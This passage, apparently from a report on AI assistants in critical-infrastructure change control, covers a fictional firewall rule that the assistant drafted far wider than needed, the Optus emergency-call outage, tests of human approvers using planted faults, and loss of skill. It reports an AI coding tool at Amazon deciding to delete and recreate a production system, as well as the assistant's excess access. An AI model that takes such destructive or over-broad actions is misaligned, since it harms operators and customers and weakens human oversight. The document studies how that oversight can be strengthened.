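| After 600 seconds | Rule stays | Rule stays | Firewall restores the old rules |
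| Excess pairs open at the end | 0 | 2,621,360 | 0 |

The timer protects the distributor from losing access to its firewall, but not from the wide rule, because the readings return and the engineer then has good reason to confirm the change.

The engineer has one more chance to notice the error after the second stage. All six substations are reporting and the fault is over, but the package still lists a third stage that opens the other 34. The sufficient rule would not have needed one. The engineer, who has a signed package with one item left, applies the third stage at 21:00.

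The change system could instead stop once a change has achieved its stated purpose and require a reason to continue. This would have kept the maintenance range out of 34 substations, but it would have left 393,204 excess pairs (6 × 65,536 − 12) at the six that staff had already repaired.

The technician could have caught the problem at the first stage by trying to reach substation 9 from an ordinary maintenance laptop while the timer was running. If the laptop had got through, nobody would have confirmed the change, and the firewall would have removed the rule when the timer ran out.

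To remove the wide rule later, the distributor has to add the sufficient rule in the same commit, because deletion alone would cut off the six substations again. It then has to close the connections that the wide rule allowed, since the firewall may keep them open, as it did after the clean-up. The rollback check in the package counts the pairs that the rules permit, so it would not detect an intruder who was still connected.

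### Changes that a saved file cannot undo

Some effects remain after the old configuration is back. Staff have to prepare for those before the change, with something other than a rollback:

| Change | What restoring the file leaves undone | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Installing new firmware | The device may refuse the older version or fail to start | A spare device with the old firmware |
| Erasing stored measurements | Everything recorded since the last backup is gone | A fresh backup that staff have tried restoring |
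| Opening a breaker | Customers have lost power and the breaker is still open | A crew and a plan for closing it safely |
| Changing a chemical dose at a waterworks | Wrongly treated water is already in the pipes | A way to stop dosing by hand and isolate the water |
| Opening network access | An intruder may have copied passwords or installed software | Connection logs and replacement passwords |

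Closing a breaker again can be more dangerous than opening it, because a crew may have started work on the line or the fault it isolated may still be there. Staff therefore have to treat reclosing as a new decision with its own checks. In physical systems such as boilers and water mains, returning a setting to its old value may add a second disturbance while the effects of the first are still spreading.

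Independent safety systems limit the damage when rollback is impossible. A protection relay measures the current itself and trips its breaker without waiting for the control network, so it still works if a firewall change goes wrong, provided the change cannot also affect the relay. Staff should not alter a relay's settings in the same maintenance window as the equipment it protects. The distributor's wide rule may already have weakened this protection, because some relays accept new settings over the substation network.

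The next resort is manual operation, in which the distributor's crews open and close breakers at the substations and report readings by radio. With only eight crews, for example, the distributor could staff the six substations that have stopped sending readings, but if all 40 had stopped, 32 would be unattended. For changes that could cut off readings, the number of crews is therefore a sensible upper limit on the number of substations in each stage.

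Staff also need practice, because those who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand, as CISA and its partners warn. These agencies ask operators to set performance thresholds below which a site reverts to non-AI systems, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in their incident plans. Vendor contracts should specify when the operator may switch off AI features.

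Switching off an assistant that only drafts changes should be easy, since no equipment depends on its output. The distributor disables its account, and engineers go back to searching logs and writing rules themselves, using the same checks and approvals. But after two years of using the assistant, they may have become slow at this work. The distributor could have each shift solve a practice fault without the assistant every month and record how long it takes.

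### The Optus emergency-call failure

On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian telecom company Optus blocked hundreds of calls to Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. Engineers at Optus and its contractor Nokia planned and reviewed the upgrade, which was not proposed by AI. Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, and the newsletter CommsDay reported the findings in detail. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, has republished those reports.

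Optus was upgrading 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had gone well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The firewall due that night was of a type that did not normally need isolating from traffic, but an Optus engineer had doubts and decided to isolate it as a precaution. To isolate a firewall safely, staff must first divert its traffic, and Optus's request to Nokia did not clearly ask for that. Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include the diversion, and three peer reviews missed the omission. The earlier successes were poor evidence about this upgrade because the engineers had changed the method.

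Staff locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then found another route, but emergency calls did not. The review, as TelSoc describes it, found warnings throughout the following 13 hours:

- An alert fired within minutes, and Nokia attributed it to the planned work. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the work was responsible, but nobody investigated.
- Checks after the change showed call failures rising, and the staff doing the checks did not notice.
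- Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure limited to certain regions.
- From 10:13 a.m., five customers reported that they could not reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on.

Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m., and service returned within minutes. Optus could have rolled back the change quickly at any point, but nobody knew a rollback was needed.

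During the Optus outage, 455 of 605 attempted emergency calls did not connect. *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (Michael West Media, 2025) reports that two deaths were related to calls that did not connect. An earlier government account, *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* (Chisholm), had linked the failure to three deaths. In July 2026 the Australian Communications and Media Authority took Optus Mobile to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of two emergency-call obligations, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 (ACMA, 2026).

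An earlier fix may have made the outage worse. A timer on Optus's network controls how long a phone keeps trying an emergency call before looking for another route. Optus had cut it from an industry norm of up to 600 seconds to ten because some Google phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. According to TelSoc, the shorter setting appears to have made phones less likely to connect through a rival network during the outage. Optus has since restored the timer to 600 seconds.

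The review attributes the failure to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed the chosen procedure exactly as written, and that the review does not establish why they chose it. Three reviewers had missed the omission, so a fourth might well have missed it too. A test emergency call from the affected region would have revealed the failure even if everyone believed the procedure was correct.

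### What to watch after a change

After a change, staff should monitor the service that people depend on as well as the alarm that prompted the work. Optus's chief executive initially said that the company's measurements had looked normal after the change, but that it did not specifically monitor whether the network carried emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The later review found that some of the checks had shown a problem. A direct test of emergency calls would have been much easier to interpret than a general failure rate.

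The distributor's alarm concerned missing readings, but control-room staff also need to operate the breakers, and commands may still fail after the readings return. Many control protocols let an operator select a breaker and then cancel before it moves, so staff can test the command path at each of the six substations without interrupting the supply.

Results should be reported separately for each site or region. If one of 40 substations stops reporting, the overall success rate is still 97.5%, which could be mistaken for normal variation. Optus has moved from national figures to regional tests and makes about 2,000 test calls a day, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). Australia has more than 300 of the areas Optus uses, so an even spread would give each about six calls a day. A failure across several states would show up within minutes, but one confined to a single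 area could go unnoticed for four hours.

Test traffic is particularly useful where the receiver cannot tell that something is missing. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls and connects them to the emergency services, saw no sign of the outage in its own systems. The failed calls never reached Telstra, so it had nothing to count. A control centre has the same difficulty with a substation that reports only when something changes. Without a regular test message, the centre cannot tell whether silence means that all is well or that the connection has failed.

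Alerts during planned work are often ambiguous because the work itself sets some of them off. Before loading a change, the distributor lists the alerts it expects and how long each should last. Staff treat any other alert as a result of the change until they find another cause, and they roll back the change if they cannot explain the alert within ten minutes. The distributor also tells its phone staff what is changing and whom to call, so that a customer's report can reach the engineer who can reverse the change.

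Staff also need records that show whom a failure affected. According to Chisholm, Optus first told the government that the outage had affected up to ten calls. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that it took until midnight, about ten hours after Optus recognised the incident, to establish that the number was over 600. Optus has since cut the time it takes to extract this data from around 12 hours to 90 minutes.

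For the distributor's firewall, the most informative record is a list of which machines use the access that the new rule opened. After a week, it would probably show traffic on 12 of the 2,621,372 new pairs. Staff should ask before removing the others, in case somebody occasionally needs one. They should immediately check any connection from an address other than the two servers, because the approved repair was only for those two.

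## Testing whether approval works and assigning responsibility

A week after the invented distributor's repair, an engineer sees how few machines use the new rule and recognises it as the one she deleted during the clean-up. Staff replace it with a rule that covers two servers and six substations, and find no sign that anyone misused the access. The distributor still has to find out whether this was a one-off lapse or its approvers usually miss faults like this.

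### Four measures of approval

An organisation can count how many proposals its approvers refuse or edit, how long they take, how many approved changes fail, and how many deliberately faulty proposals they catch. The first three are cheap because the change system already holds the data, but all four can look good while errors get through:

| Measure | What it can hide | How the wide rule counts |
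|---|---|---|
| Share refused or edited | Approvers correct the wording and miss the fault | An ordinary approval |
| Decision time | The package was open while the approver was on the phone | Several minutes, which looks careful |
| Failed changes | Harm that sets off no alarm | A success, because the readings returned |
| Planted faults caught | Faults unlike the planted ones | A miss, if testers plant rules like it |

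The share of changes that approvers refuse falls when the assistant improves, but also when approvers stop reading. Recording what each approver's edit changed helps distinguish these causes, because narrowing a rule is better evidence of checking than correcting a device's name. Decision time is mainly useful for spotting decisions made too quickly for the approver to have read the proposal, such as four seconds for a whole change package.

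Approval is supposed to prevent failed changes, but their number also depends on the assistant and the automatic checks. A month without failures may only mean that the assistant proposed nothing harmful. If the organisation plants faults in some proposed changes, it knows which ones approvers should reject and can measure directly how many they catch.

### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports have tested people this way for at least two decades. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted the image. If it did, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted image, because the bag itself could also contain a weapon.

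The practice also helps because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Planted images show screeners threats more often and give them feedback they almost never get from real work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

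Reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. More images were needed because the average score rose towards 90%, which left smaller differences between screeners to detect. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, where a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any of them had seen.

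They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on covert tests, so the scores reflect some ability to detect real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the planted images. An airport therefore can't assume that a screener who scores 90% on planted images will find 90% of real prohibited items.

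One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may make the method less effective. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large library of representative threats. The distributor's best source of planted faults is its assistant's past drafts, each with one detail changed. If every planted fault were a "/16" rule, which covers 65,536 addresses, engineers would soon learn to look for little else.

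### Keeping a planted proposal off live equipment

A planted proposal has to look real to the approver but be impossible to load. It can be labeled as a test in the database so that the change system refuses it, but if a software fault loses the label, the system will treat the proposal as genuine.

Labelling the genuine proposals is safer. The distributor's change system adds a hidden digital signature to each real draft and loads only packages that have one. The testing software has neither the signing key nor a password for the firewall, so a planted package can't load even if every other safeguard fails. Each approval covers the hash of one exact package, so an engineer who approves a planted rule has not authorised any other change.

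The change system reveals the test as soon as the engineer decides. If the testers made the planted proposal by altering a real one, the engineer then gets the original as a new package and reviews it from the beginning, as a screener does with the bag.

People can also bypass these barriers. An engineer convinced by a planted rule might type it in by hand, which is another reason to let only the change system alter the firewall. A planted story about a silent substation might send a crew out for nothing, so the distributor changes only the proposed fix and leaves the alarms as they are. It also plants nothing during a fault that affects customers or control-room readings. Before the first test and after every update to the change system, staff deliberately approve a planted package and confirm that the spare firewall on the bench receives nothing.

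Engineers should know that the tests exist, as the airport's screeners did, but not when to expect one.

### How many planted faults are enough

Checking that a team's miss rate is below some limit takes fewer tests than ranking its members. If approvers miss a share *p* of planted faults, the probability that they catch all of *n* is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a team misses 10% of faulty changes, the probability that it catches 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. Catching all 29 therefore supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, meaning that a team with a miss rate of 10% or more would do this less than 5% of the time. Catching 28 in a row is not quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052. To support a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence, the team has to catch 59 in a row.

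The team can also pass with a few misses if the test is longer:

| Faults missed | Planted faults needed to support a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The distributor should choose the test's length in advance, because testers who keep adding faults until the result looks good may eventually pass by luck. The short test is also hard to pass. A team that misses only 5% of faults has a 23% chance of catching all 29, so one miss doesn't show that its approvers perform poorly.

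Very poor checking shows up much faster. If the team misses the first five planted faults, the distributor can be 95% confident that the team misses more than half, since a team that caught half would miss all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

An approver who refused everything would catch all 29 faults, so the distributor also has to count how many sound proposals its engineers refuse. The airport data lack an equivalent count because the system recorded only whether screeners found the planted items. Some other systems insert complete images of bags, including harmless ones, which lets airports measure false alarms too.

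A small site may need a long time to collect 29 results. The airport's screeners each saw an average of 345 planted images in half a year, but at a rate of 2.9% each had to screen about 12,000 bags to see that many. The distributor's approvers see 53 proposals in the invented month, once routine changes are taken out. Planting faults at 2.9% would give them about 1.5 a month, so collecting 29 results would take 19 months. At 10% it would take between five and six months, but planted faults would then outnumber the month's three real ones. Those 29 results would also cover only the team as a whole. If six engineers shared the reviews and the distributor wanted 29 results for each, it would need almost three years even at 10%, and would probably have replaced the assistant's model more than once by then.

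### Simulators and past incidents

A simulator is quicker, because six engineers could each spend an afternoon reviewing ten packages, five of them faulty, which would give the distributor 30 results on faulty packages in a day. The simulator can also recreate the pressure of an outage, when the distributor doesn't plant faults in live work. This matters because the engineers approved the wide rule while six substations were out of view.

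However, engineers who know they are in an exercise will probably be more alert than usual, and half of the packages they check are faulty, far more than they would see in real life. The sample-size calculation also assumes that the results are independent, but an engineer who overlooks one wide rule may well overlook the next. The distributor should therefore treat its simulator score as a best case, and plant a few faults in live work to see whether engineers do noticeably worse there. Airports use similar covert tests.

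Past incidents are a good source of realistic packages. *Selector brings Git-based workflows and incident replay to network AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) describes a product that runs an AI agent on a customer's old incidents before the agent is deployed, and compares its response with the recorded outcome. A site can also use old incidents to test approvers. The site restores the logs, configurations and documents as they stood at the time, has the current assistant draft a fix, and gives the package to engineers who did not work on the fault. This requires no live equipment, and one incident can test several people.

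A recorded outcome is sometimes the wrong standard for scoring a replay. A week earlier, the distributor's record of the firewall fault would have read "readings restored, no problems found", and a replay scored against it would have counted refusing the wide rule as a mistake. Before using an old incident, someone has to check whether the original fix did more than it needed to.

### Loss of skill

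Approvers can also get worse at the work they check, because the assistant now does most of it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The clinics then used the AI on some days but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, before and after doctors began using it regularly.

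The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, for instance, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

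A newer trial found no loss of detection skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before the period and 30.0% after it. But some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The AI also didn't significantly change what the experienced doctors found while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much.

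The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI for a while. That would help little in a control room, where the assistant is most likely to fail during a period of regular use and engineers would have to take over that day.

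No comparable measurements from control rooms appear to have been published. Pendleton and colleagues forecast that AI in critical infrastructure will gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer opportunities to step in. Even as a forecast, this is a good reason for regular drills without the assistant, because the assistant takes practice away from the people who would have to step in.

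Judging whether a firewall rule is too wide takes much the same knowledge as writing a narrow one, so drills are worth the time even for an engineer who will always have an assistant and may not need to write rules quickly. Besides its monthly practice faults, the distributor could imitate the Polish clinics by switching the assistant off on randomly chosen days when nothing urgent is happening, which would provide both practice and a fair comparison. Detecting the drop in Poland took more than 1,400 examinations, so a dozen pass-or-fail results a year would reveal only a drastic decline. The distributor also needs some results from before the assistant arrives to compare with later ones.

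### What an investigator needs

When a harmful change does get through, investigators have to reconstruct what the assistant knew and what the approvers saw. For the wide rule, a complete record answers these questions:

| Record | What the distributor's investigators learn |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Staff updated the model a month earlier, and only the new version prefers address ranges |
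| Inputs, including failed searches | Nobody had loaded the project plan |
| Original proposal | The assistant chose the range, not an engineer |
| Package as the approvers saw it | The excess access was in the fifth row |
| Edits | None, so nobody tried to narrow the rule |
| Approvers and times | The second engineer could see the first one's signature |
| Identity behind each action | The assistant drafted, two people approved and the change system loaded the rule |

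Bilal and colleagues call the record of an assistant's queries an evidence trace and treat it as one of the system's outputs. A reviewer can use it to judge whether the queries could distinguish between possible causes and whether the results justified the proposal. The distributor's trace would contain good evidence for the cause of the fault, but nothing to justify admitting the other 65,534 addresses.

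Giving the assistant its own identity, as CISA and its partners recommend, also keeps it from getting all of an engineer's permissions. The record should include planted proposals too, labelled as tests once the test is over, so that nobody later mistakes one for a real attempt to open the network.

An isolated site also needs its own time server, since its devices can't set their clocks over the internet. If the firewall's clock were half an hour fast, the readings would seem to have stopped before the clean-up, and investigators might rule out the real cause.

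### The Amazon outages

Amazon's disputes with the press in 2026, all over internet-connected systems, show how hard it is to agree on the cause of a failure that involves an AI tool. In February the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. The Standard relays that in one of them, in December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had the same permissions as an operator and that nobody else had to review their changes.

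Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and the report of a second AWS event was "entirely false". It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Anyone with the same permissions could indeed have deleted the environment, but the permissions don't explain why Kiro did, and an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon addressed the access problem with new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

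A second dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody removed the phrase before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have.

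The wiki incident is the closest to using an air-gapped copilot, because the AI only gave advice, based on an old document, and a person carried it out.

Accounts of the approval rules that followed also conflict. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, and that Amazon denied this. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation required before each change. Amazon's denial and the reported reset could both be accurate if the reset applied to every change on those systems, AI-assisted or not.

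*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer argued in June that human review of AI breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent. None of these accounts gives a catch rate for Amazon's reviewers before or after the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra reviews helped.

### Dividing responsibility between approver, employer and vendor

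"User error" could refer to at least two people in the December outage: the engineer who let Kiro make the changes and whoever gave the role too much access. Amazon was the employer and also sells Kiro to other companies. It therefore had a commercial reason to blame the permissions rather than the tool, though this does not make its explanation wrong.

Employers also influence how people use a tool. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised job guideline under which the outcome matters most, whichever tools an engineer uses. This standard is clear and stops people from blaming the AI for work they approved. But it is fair only if engineers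 can decline to use a tool they don't trust, which is harder when managers count how often they use it.

Vendors tend to give customers much of the responsibility. In a security notice about flaws in Kiro and a related tool, AWS (2025) recommends that customers set their own controls under a "shared responsibility" model. That is reasonable for permissions, which only the customer can set, but less so for how the AI model tends to behave, which the vendor can test across many networks before each release.

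A workable principle, legal duties aside, is that each party answers for what it could have found out and changed. Applied to the wide rule, it gives this division:

| Party | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Approvers | They could have asked what the 2,621,360 excess pairs were for, and refused to sign without an answer |
| Distributor | It could have loaded the project plan, limited address ranges, put the excess access at the top of the package and tested its approvers |
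| Vendor | It could have tested whether the new model proposes wider rules than the old one, and warned customers |

The distributor has the longest list because it designed the approval process. The vendor's share of responsibility depends on what it knew, which may be very little because no usage data leaves an isolated network. The contract should therefore require the distributor to report harmful proposals to the vendor, and the vendor to include a list of known faults with each update. Otherwise, each isolated customer may have to discover the same fault separately.

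Testing other approvers can help settle how much blame the two engineers deserve. The distributor removes the names from the wide rule's package, mixes it in with sound proposals, and gives them all to ten engineers from other shifts who have not heard about the case. Seven approve the wide rule. Disciplining the original two would do little good when most of their colleagues would have approved it too, so the distributor moves the count of excess access to the top of the screen and repeats the test with different engineers.
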